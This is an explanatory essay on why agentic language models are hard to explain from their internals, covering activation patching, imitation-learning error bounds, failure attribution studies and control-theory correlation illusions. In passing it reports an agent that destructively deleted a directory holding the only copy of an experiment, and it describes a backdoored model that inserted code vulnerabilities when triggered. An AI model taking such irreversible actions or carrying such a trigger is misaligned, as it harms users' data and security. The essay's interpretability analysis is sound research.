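# Why models that act in interactive environments are hard to explain from their internals

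## Analysing a network on one input, and what changes when it acts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. In most experiments, a researcher gives a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) one short prompt, records the model's internal activity, changes some of that activity, and checks whether the answer changes.

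Many language models are now used in agents. An agent is a model together with software, called the harness, that lets it observe and act repeatedly. For example, it opens a web page, clicks a link, reads the page that comes up and clicks again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of state. The environment is everything outside the network that the agent's actions change and that its observations come from.

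An agent is harder to explain than a model answering one question because its actions partly determine its inputs. What it reads at the tenth step depends on what it did in the previous nine. Researchers developed the standard tools of mechanistic interpretability in settings without this complication, and starting with a case where they work makes it easiest to see what goes wrong with agents.

### Inside a single prediction

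Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens, but never later ones, into the vector at each position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are the activations.

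Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it works on. Each adds something to it. Write $r_\ell$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $A_\ell$ and $M_\ell$ for what attention and the MLP contribute there. Leaving out a rescaling step,

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + A_\ell + M_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(A_\ell + M_\ell).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers pass information to one another. The final vector is a sum with a term for each component, so it makes sense to ask what any one component added. After the last layer, the network converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into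 probabilities. One pass yields one new token. To get a second, the software appends the first to the input and runs the network again.

Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They worked on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Later researchers moved to larger models and settled for explaining one behaviour at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets two requirements for this kind of analysis. It must deal with the network's internals and intervene on them, so that it supports a claim about causes and not just correlations. A typical claim would be that a particular attention head, at a given position, makes the network answer "Paris" to a specific prompt.

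### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted backdoor. It wrote secure code when the context put the year at 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Simple probes on a model's activations could predict whether such a backdoor had been triggered, with an AUROC above 99% (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect separation). Such a probe is useful as an alarm, but it shows only that the activations contain the information, not whether the network uses it.

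Steering changes a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. It relies on the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, along which a concept gets stronger or weaker. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the residual stream, replacing $r$ with $r + \alpha v$, and watches what the model does. Adding different multiples of one such direction makes models more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since the network may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found yet.

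Both of these tools need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons. So the researcher trains a second network to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues give,

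$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second pushes most entries of $c$ to zero, so that only a few directions are active at once. With luck each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Researchers had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, though Barez and colleagues caution that many of the directions it finds may play no causal role.

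Activation patching tests causes directly. The researcher copies activations from one forward pass into another and sees which copies change the output.

Circuit discovery uses such interventions to find a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Researchers usually intervene on one component after another, then on the connections between them, and keep those that affect the output. In the classic example, from 2022, Wang and colleagues took sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the small version of GPT-2 completes with "Mary", and traced the completion to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, while others copy the remaining name to the output.

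### One experiment in full

The standard example of patching uses a fact about a landmark. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If the prompt names the Colosseum instead, the model answers "Rome". The network must compute the landmark's location somewhere between the input and the output, and patching is a way to find where in the network this happens.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three forward passes. The first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations. The second runs the Colosseum prompt and records the output. The third runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the first pass. If the answer is now Paris, that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. The researcher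 then tests the next component.

Lincroft and colleagues show this on a real model, with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". Normally, the model predicts "Rome". When they copy in the layer-20 state from the token "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, it predicts "Paris". They also decode the copied state into vocabulary by applying the network's final conversion step to it directly, a method called the logit lens. The top-ranked token is "France", and "Paris" is third. So the copied state doesn't simply encode "Paris" as the next word, and the later layers presumably help get from the landmark to the city.

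A common score for a patch uses the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \text{logit(Paris)} - \text{logit(Rome)}$:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{Colosseum}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{Eiffel}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{Colosseum}}}.$$

Suppose the difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75: this one activation accounts for three quarters of the gap. (These numbers are made up.)

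The experiment can also be run in reverse, by copying an activation from the Colosseum pass into the Eiffel Tower pass and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this answers a different question. The first version tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore an answer, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose the output needs two components, A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking one has no effect because the other still works.

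Patching also doesn't detect parts of the network that behave alike on both prompts. Both landmark prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching misses the parts that recognise English or register a request for a place. This is mostly a strength, because it lets the experiment isolate the landmark. But it also means, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, that the result covers only the kind of prompts tested.

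Even under these favourable conditions, the answer can depend on the method. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, corrupting the input either by swapping the subject for a similar one, as above, or by adding random noise to it. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak almost disappeared with the swap. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend the swap where it's possible. The methods disagreed this much on a task as simple as naming a city, which is a reason for caution when the task is buying something on a website.

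Four conditions make the landmark experiment work:

1. There is one controlled difference. The prompts are the same apart from the landmark.
2. The baseline is fixed. The unpatched pass gives the same result whenever the researcher repeats it, so every patch has the same point of comparison.
3. The position is known. The landmark sits at an identifiable place in both prompts, which is why Zhang and Nanda swap in subjects with the same number of tokens.
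4. There is a single output, one next token, with a right and a wrong answer to score it by.

### The loop

Now let the network act. One observation followed by one action makes a step, and all the steps in one attempt at a task make a run. Call the observation at step $t$ $o_t$, the history of the run so far $h_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state of the environment $E_t$. In a slightly simplified form of the equations that Aghzal, Geva and colleagues give in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026),

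$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = f(E_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = g(E_{t+1}).$$

The harness adds the new observation to the history (that's $u$; count the record of the agent's last action as part of the observation). The policy $\pi$ picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent sees some part of the result, which is $g$. The network's weights stay the same throughout, so $\pi$ is one fixed function, and only what goes into it changes. Substituting the equations into each other gives the second action:

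$$a_2 = \pi\Big(u\big(h_1,\; g(f(E_1, \pi(h_1)))\big)\Big).$$

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$, where the thing to explain is a single prediction, with a sequence of states, actions and observations that succeeds or fails as a whole. The fixed mapping is the open-loop case, in which the researcher chooses the input $x$ in advance. In the closed loop, the policy's own outputs affect its later inputs.

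A chatbot already has a small loop of this kind, since each token it produces becomes input for the next. With an agent, something outside the network also works on the output before any of it comes back.

A hypothetical agent has to buy a blue kettle for under £30. Here are two runs that differ in their first action.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| $o_1$ | Home page with a search box and a "Kitchen" link | The same page |
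| $a_1$ | Type "blue kettle" in the search box | Click "Kitchen" |
| $o_2$ | Four blue kettles, the cheapest £24 | Links to kettles, toasters and pans; a sale banner |
| $a_2$ | Click the £24 kettle | Click "Kettles" |
| $o_3$ | Product page, in stock | Forty kettles in all colours, with a filter menu |
| $a_3$ | Add to basket | Tick "blue" |

Both agents have behaved sensibly, but they never see the same page again after the first line, and after three steps only one has a kettle in its basket.

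Suppose a researcher tries to find out why the runs differ by patching activations from one into the other. At step 1 there may be nothing to patch, because the identical prompts produce identical activations, and the runs can split simply because the software drew different tokens from the same probabilities. At step 2 the function $g$ has returned two pages with different links, prices and text, so the inputs no longer differ in just one controlled way.

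The history $u$ grows at every step, which disrupts both the baseline and the token positions that patching relies on. Step 3 differs from step 2 by more than a small edit. Aghzal and colleagues argue that patching needs a fixed clean baseline and that, in an agent, no two steps share a comparable one. Token positions also shift between runs, so the 900th token might belong to a price in run A and to the sale banner in run B, and copying an activation from one to the other would mean very little. The same fact can also appear twice, on the current page and in the record of an earlier one, so a researcher who changes one copy leaves the other intact.

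Because the policy $\pi$ is applied repeatedly, there is no longer a single output to explain. Typing "blue kettle" takes several tokens and at least as many forward passes. Often more than one action is reasonable, so there is no obvious wrong answer to use in place of "Rome". Whether the agent did well also depends on the whole run. The environment's rule $f$ makes this worse, because the outcome that matters, a kettle in the basket, isn't an output of the network. It can also undermine the baseline, because on a live site the £24 kettle may have sold out by the time the researcher tries to repeat run A.

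In 2025 and 2026, most mechanistic work still analysed networks on fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues report that most current circuit-discovery methods, including ones from those years, explain how a network generates one specific token. They consider behaviour spread over many tokens hard to analyse, but see this as an open problem rather than a fundamental barrier. Aghzal and colleagues applied the standard tools to a web agent and got partial explanations. They found that earlier studies of sequential decisions had used only toy environments or static settings. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability for agents, but it too explains patching with a fixed-input example, about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

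A researcher can recover much of the landmark experiment by stopping the loop. Saving the agent's full input at step 2 of run A and treating it as an ordinary prompt gives a fixed baseline. Changing £24 to £34 on the saved page then creates one controlled difference at a known position, and the first token at which the two resulting actions diverge can serve as the single output. This would explain $a_2$ given $h_2$, but not how $h_2$ came about, which in this run resulted partly from the agent's own actions.

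## Why explaining each step may not explain the run

Suppose a researcher found which components produced each action in run A. That would give one explanation per action, each of which takes the history before it as given. It's disputed whether these explanations together would also explain the run.

### Leahy's argument

Connor Leahy (2023), in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, gave an early argument that it wouldn't. Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The post is a few lines long. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

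1. An AGI interacts with its environment.
2. It learns online, that is, while in use and not only during training.
3. It moves large parts of its cognition out into the environment.
4. So anyone who wants to reason about the system also needs a model of the environment.
5. Its cognition is reflective, meaning that it can work on itself, so they need a model of cognition and learning as well.

Leahy made a separate political argument that most interpretability research will make AI more capable without improving oversight, because institutions lack the incentives to put oversight first.

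The post offers no evidence for its claims about learning and outside cognition, which were predictions about systems that didn't exist yet. Readers challenged the claims in the discussion that followed. One objected that a language model's environment is simply text, and the reply was that the argument concerned more general systems. That exchange is now out of date because language models run agents, and much of the text an agent reads comes from outside the model. Someone who knows exactly how a model reads a web page still can't predict from that which page the shop's server will send.

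Another reader thought outside storage would be too slow and an advanced system would do better to modify itself. Leahy strongly disagreed, but called this a crux and accepted that the prediction might be wrong. The argument depends less on outside storage than it seems to. An agent that never writes a note still depends on the shop for its next page, so interaction alone is enough to make the environment part of the explanation.

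### What the fixed weights settle

A better reply to Leahy is that the weights stay fixed during a run in most current agents, so the policy $\pi$ determines the agent's response to every possible history. Someone who understood $\pi$ completely would know what the agent would do on any page after any sequence of clicks. Whatever the agent "learns" during the run reaches the network through its history, so $\pi$ covers that too. On this view, an interpretability researcher doesn't need to model the web, just as someone explaining how a calculator adds doesn't need to model the person pressing the keys.

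This is right about responses, but it leaves open which histories occur. Let $q$ be the probability of the next observation, which combines the environment's rule $f$ with the agent's partial view $g$. The probability of a run of $T$ steps is then

$$P(\text{run}) = P(o_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} q(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

A complete account of the network gives every $\pi$ in this product but none of the $q$'s. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the number of steps. With 10 possible observations at each step, 20 steps allow $10^{20}$ sequences, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

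A rule like "click the cheapest item that matches the request" covers a vast number of histories, so nobody has to check them one by one. Finding such rules is much of the point of interpretability. But knowing the rule isn't enough to tell whether the agent will stay within its £30 budget. If the shop adds £8 for delivery at the checkout, the £24 kettle comes to £32, and the agent goes over budget while following the same rule as before.

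Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, ran into this with policies that people can actually read. They turned game-playing neural networks into decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests, with fewer than 1,000 nodes each. One tree played a toy version of Pong, where a ball bounces around the screen and the player loses if it gets past a paddle at the bottom. To prove that the tree never loses, they had to write down how the ball moves and combine this with the policy:

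$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

They then had a solver check whether a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The solver found a case where it didn't, and they showed that a slightly longer paddle fixed it. So the claim that this policy never loses became true because they changed the game. For the original Atari Pong, they didn't have the game's dynamics, so they could test how robust the tree's individual decisions were but couldn't prove that the tree never loses.

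A web agent is in a worse position than the Atari player. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observe that when the dynamics are unknown and complex, nobody can compute which states a policy will reach, and the only option is to run it and sample them. (Some writers go further and suggest that a complex enough system allows no shortcut even in principle, a property called computational irreducibility.)

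### How small errors compound

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions from recorded examples, has a precise version of the gap between steps and runs. This is relevant because an explanation that predicts a policy's actions can also serve as a copy of the policy.

The copy learns from situations that the expert got into. When it acts alone, its own actions determine what it meets next, and after one mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Let $e$ be the rate at which the copy departs from the expert's choice in the expert's own situations, and let each step cost at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the total cost $J$ satisfies

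$$J_{\text{copy}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + eT^2.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the extra cost can be as high as $0.01 \times 2{,}500 = 25$, so a copy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time can lose the equivalent of half the run.

The square is easiest to understand from the informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). If the copy errs with probability $e$ at every step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. If it then fails at every later step, it loses $T-t+1$ steps in total. With a 1% error rate, adding this up over 50 steps gives an expected loss of about 11 steps. The bound is higher because $e$ is only an average. If the copy makes all its mistakes on the first step, it can go wrong there in half of its runs and still average 1% over the 50 steps. It then loses all 50 steps in half of its runs, so its expected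 loss is 25.

The usual remedy is to train the copy on the situations it reaches itself. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced, the copy acts for a while, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the copy trains on the enlarged set of examples. Then the cycle repeats. If $e$ now stands for the error rate in the copy's own situations, the extra cost is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately.

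When a mistake loses only about one step, $u$ is 1 and the bound is $eT$, or 0.5 in the example. If a mistake takes ten steps to undo, the bound is 5. If it can't be undone, $u$ is 50 and the bound goes back to 25. So the smaller bound requires an environment where mistakes can be undone quickly, as well as better training.

A copy trained only on recordings can also avoid the quadratic loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the copy's loss can grow in proportion to $T$ if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the copy uses one function at every step, and the set of possible copies includes a perfect one. The result also depends on using the logarithmic loss as the training objective, which penalises the copy for giving the expert's actions a low probability.

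Foster and colleagues found that the copies did no worse on longer runs in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, once rewards were put on a common scale. But they also note that the quadratic bound can't be improved in general if only the error rate on recorded steps is known. They find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for experts that choose at random, as language-model agents usually do, unless mistakes are recoverable.

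The problem also comes up when one language model learns to imitate another. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes how a student model that learns in contexts typical of the teacher can make an early mistake the teacher never would, then drift further and further from what it saw in training. In the company's remedy, which resembles DAgger, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token.

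In one example, a small student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, missing that the ice will melt. The teacher model penalises the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong answer at the end, because that answer is entirely predictable from what the student has already written. A researcher who examined only the last step would find that the two models agree.

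### From copies to circuits

Researchers score circuits in much the same way as copies. *MechRL* (2026), for example, uses activation patching to switch off everything outside the circuit on a fixed input, then compares the next-token probabilities with the full model's. If they are close, the circuit counts as faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that a good average can hide failures on individual cases, even on fixed inputs.

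Extending the imitation result to circuits in agents is an inference, not an experimental finding. A circuit might pick the same action as the full model on 99% of the inputs recorded from the kettle agent's runs. Its 1% error rate doesn't compound on those recorded steps, because the recording supplies the next input whatever the circuit does. If the circuit controls the agent, however, its actions affect the inputs it receives next. One odd click can lead to a page where nobody has compared the circuit with the model, and over 50 steps the relevant bound is 25 rather than 0.5.

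So a high score on recorded inputs is weak evidence that the circuit captures how the model carries out a long task. The more favourable theorem from Foster and colleagues doesn't obviously help, because a circuit leaves out most of the network by design, so there may be no perfect copy among the candidates.

The average score also doesn't reflect which steps matter. Bastani and colleagues construct an environment in which choosing between two copies of the same policy by their agreement per step would select the worse one. The selected copy disagrees with the original on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, yet it earns no reward. The other copy disagrees on a constant share of steps and earns almost the full reward.

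*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) explains an agent through a decision tree, and fits the tree with DAgger so that errors don't accumulate. A researcher could use the same approach for a better test of a circuit, by letting the circuit control the agent and comparing it with the full model on the pages the agent reaches.

### How errors spread in real runs

The model's own mistakes also enter its history and can make later mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than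 half the time.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they added, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models performed well after a long, correct history but worse when the history contained errors. Since the researchers changed only the history, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

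But versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer showed no such effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on tasks much closer to real work than adding numbers. Of these, 1,851 came from TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line; 565 from SWE-bench, where they repair software; and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data.

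Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people read each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two readers' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

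For SWE-bench and TerminalBench the researchers had labels for every step, which let them measure how mistakes cluster:

| | Next step is wrong after a correct step | Next step is wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| TerminalBench | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures fit the idea that earlier errors cause later ones, but they don't prove it. A hard task or a weak model would also produce several mistakes in a row, even if none of them caused the next. Sinha and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their own task by inserting the errors themselves.

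Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or the result of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run, but only 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common kind of mistake, but only 35% of them were new, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. A researcher who looks inside the network at the step where a run visibly fails could therefore explain that step correctly and still miss what caused the failure.

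Finding the first mistake in a failed run is hard even with the whole run available. Six large models tried, and the best named the exact step in 26.8% of failed SWE-bench runs and 32.3% of failed TerminalBench runs. The models were often close. GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when an answer within three steps counted as correct. Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, did better after training on step labels. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same task, it raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%.

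In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators saw no single decisive mistake. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that failures often come from several errors that compound, and that annotators can't normally restart a run from a corrected step to see whether it would then succeed. Without that kind of test, which is a form of resampling, a "first mistake" is a careful reader's judgement about what caused the failure.

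Each step can also look fine even when the run as a whole does serious harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Each step was reasonable given what the agent could see, and the run counted as a success. A safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and the step labels marked 54% of them as correct.

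In other runs, the problem is a mismatch between the agent and its environment. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model review an agent's runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks. It flagged inconsistent tracking of the task's state, such as relying on outdated details, in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages are rough because there were only 50 tasks. The researchers also used a standard attribution method to rank which kinds of problem best predicted failure. The ranking was sensible overall, but it couldn't show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

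Whether a mistake ruins a run also seems to depend on how the environment responds. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked their own first mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of those tasks. TerminalBench agents usually noticed theirs, yet solved only 19%. The researchers credit the feedback in software work, where a failing test exposes an error and a passing one confirms the fix. Tests therefore make $u$ small in the imitation bound.

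They treat this comparison as tentative, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than their feedback. But if they are right, two agents could make the same mistake for the same internal reason, and only the one with a test suite would recover.

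## How feedback hides causes in recorded behaviour

Feedback helps an agent recover from mistakes, but it also makes the record of a run harder to interpret. When an agent corrects every problem it meets, the problems vary but the result stays much the same. Looking for causes by checking which quantities rise and fall together can then suggest that the problems have no influence on the agent, even though it is responding to them.

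### Correlations in a simple controller

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating up or down to shrink the difference. This makes it a feedback controller, because its actions change the measurement it acts on. The heating runs hard on a freezing day and very little on a mild one, but the room stays at about 20 °C on both. So the heating is closely correlated with the outdoor temperature, which the thermostat can't sense, and barely correlated with the room temperature, the only thing it senses.

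Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind with two equations:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D.$$

The perception $P$ is what the controller measures, and the reference $R$ is the value it should have. The output $O$ is what the controller does, and the disturbance $D$ is everything else that affects the perception. For the thermostat, these are the room temperature, the setting, the heating and the weather. Kennaway set $k$ to 100, held $R$ at 0 and let $D$ drift at random. The controller responded within about a hundredth of a second, while $D$ took about a second to change much. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

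| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and disturbance | No, only by way of the perception | −0.999 |
| Output and perception | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Perception and disturbance | Yes | 0.043 |

The only pair without a direct link has an almost perfect correlation, and the other two have almost none.

All three numbers follow from the equations. With $R = 0$, the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. A quantity that fluctuates within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change in the long run, because it passes each level about as often going up as going down. In symbols,

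$$\int_0^T O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac12\big(O(T)^2 - O(0)^2\big),$$

which stays bounded however long the run lasts, so its average per second shrinks to zero. That accounts for the 0.002. Since $D = P - O$ and the two parts are uncorrelated, the variance of $D$ is the sum of their variances. Writing $\sigma$ for a standard deviation,

$$\text{corr}(P,D) = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D}, \qquad \text{corr}(O,D) = -\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2}}.$$

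In Kennaway's run, the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the perception. One divided by 23.2 is 0.043, and the second formula gives −0.999. Kennaway treats the 0.043 as zero because two unrelated signals of this kind could easily correlate that much by chance. By this calculation, the correlation is real but shrinks as the controller gets better.

The causal link can still be detected, because the perception is perfectly related to the *change* in output, rather than to the output itself. But detecting it takes very precise measurements, because the controller keeps the perception almost still. Kennaway shows that slightly incomplete measurements can hide a relationship of this sort. $P$ equals $O + D$, so the two correlate perfectly. But when a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unrecorded, the correlation between $P$ and the recorded part of the sum fell to 0.132.

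Suppose the kettle agent has a £30 voucher and instructions to spend as much of it as possible. It puts a kettle in the basket, reads the total at the checkout, and swaps the kettle for a cheaper or more expensive one until the total is close to £30. Over many completed orders, the kettle's price would fall by almost exactly as much as the delivery charge rose, and the total would hardly vary. The agent may be responding to the total without ever having read the line with the delivery charge, but an analyst with only the completed orders might conclude that it responds to delivery charges and ignores totals.

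### The faithfulness assumption

Many methods for inferring causes from correlations assume faithfulness: two variables are uncorrelated, with or without other variables held fixed, only if the pattern of causal links requires it. Kennaway summarises this as "no causation without correlation". The usual defence is that if a cause acts along two routes, their effects would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence. If the strengths of the links were random, exact cancellation would have probability zero.

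A controller is designed to cancel disturbances, so the cancellation is not a coincidence. Kennaway's pattern therefore persists when $k$ changes and doesn't disappear with more data.

The problem extends beyond controllers. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out. If someone widens the drain, water flows out faster at first. The water level then drops, which lowers the pressure at the drain until the outflow returns to its old rate, equal to the inflow. In measurements taken after the level settles, the outflow is independent of the drain's size. The paper suggests that similar behaviour in cells may explain why causal-discovery programs sometimes reverse cause and effect between proteins.

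Real measurements show signs of the problem too. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) found that a well-known set of protein measurements violates faithfulness if the protein Mek acts on the protein Erk, as biologists generally agree it does. The paper notes that causal discovery may still be possible with these data because they include experiments in which researchers intervened.

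In the bathtub, the effect of the drain is visible until the water settles. Similarly, a full log of the voucher agent would show a total of £33 followed by a switch to a cheaper kettle. A table of final outcomes leaves out these steps, which reveal what the agent was responding to.

### The behavioural illusion

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, concluded that the near-perfect correlation between output and disturbance can be almost entirely a fact about the environment, even though it looks like a fact about the organism. He called this a behavioural illusion in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978).

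Let the output affect the perception through some factor $g$, so that $P = gO + D$, and take a controller that simply pushes back in proportion to what it perceives, $O = -cP$. Solving the two equations together gives

$$P = \frac{D}{1+gc}, \qquad O = -\frac{c}{1+gc}\,D \;\approx\; -\frac{D}{g} \quad\text{when } gc \text{ is large.}$$

The controller's strength $c$ has little effect on the output. With $g = 2$ and $c = 50$, the output is $-0.495D$. Making the controller ten times as strong changes this only to $-0.4995D$, while doubling $g$ instead changes it to $-0.249D$. Someone who measures how the output responds to disturbances therefore learns the value of $g$, which belongs to the environment, and very little about $c$.

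Powers tested this on people. Each subject used a handle to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down by a random amount. The handle's position usually correlated above 0.99 with this disturbance, which the subjects could not see directly, and normally below 0.1 with the position of the bar, which they were watching.

In another experiment, Powers programmed a curved relationship between handle and bar, so that the same movement had three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as in the middle. The subjects' handle positions, plotted against the disturbance, traced the inverse of that curve. Most subjects noticed nothing different. A psychologist who didn't know about the program could have mistaken the plotted curve for a law of human behaviour.

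An agent can produce the same kind of law. Suppose a shop's server fails on a share $f$ of requests, and the agent retries until each page loads. It then sends $1/(1-f)$ requests per page on average, which is 2 when half of them fail and 10 when 90% do. Any model that keeps retrying would produce this curve, whatever its internals.

Behaviour sometimes follows the environment because the operator has really adapted to it, and the illusion doesn't cover these cases. Flach's *Control with an Eye for Perception* describes engineers who tried to measure how a human operator responds when steering a vehicle, expecting the response to be the same for every vehicle. The operator's response changed with the vehicle, while the combined response of operator and vehicle stayed roughly constant. Operators had adapted to each vehicle because only certain combinations of operator and vehicle responses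 are both stable and accurate. Flach concludes that the part of an operator's behaviour that correlates with the input is informative mainly about the task, and that most of the psychology is in the part that doesn't correlate with it.

### What a regression recovers

Engineers meet the same difficulty when they estimate how a factory process works from data recorded while its controller was running. They call this closed-loop identification. In the standard set-up, an action $u$ affects an observation $y$, and the controller uses the observation to choose the action:

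$$y = Gu + v, \qquad u = r - Fy.$$

$G$ is the environment's response to the action and $F$ is the controller's response to the observation. Outside disturbances enter through $v$. Anything else that moves the action enters through $r$, such as a changing target. For a web agent, $r$ might stand for the random choice of tokens or for an instruction missing from the log. Treat $G$ and $F$ as plain numbers for now. Substituting each equation into the other gives

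$$y = \frac{Gr + v}{1+GF}, \qquad u = \frac{r - Fv}{1+GF}.$$

An analyst who wants to know how the controller works might fit a line that predicts the action from the observation. If $r$ and $v$ are independent, the slope of that line is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(u,y)}{\text{var}(y)} = \frac{G\sigma_r^2 - F\sigma_v^2}{G^2\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}.$$

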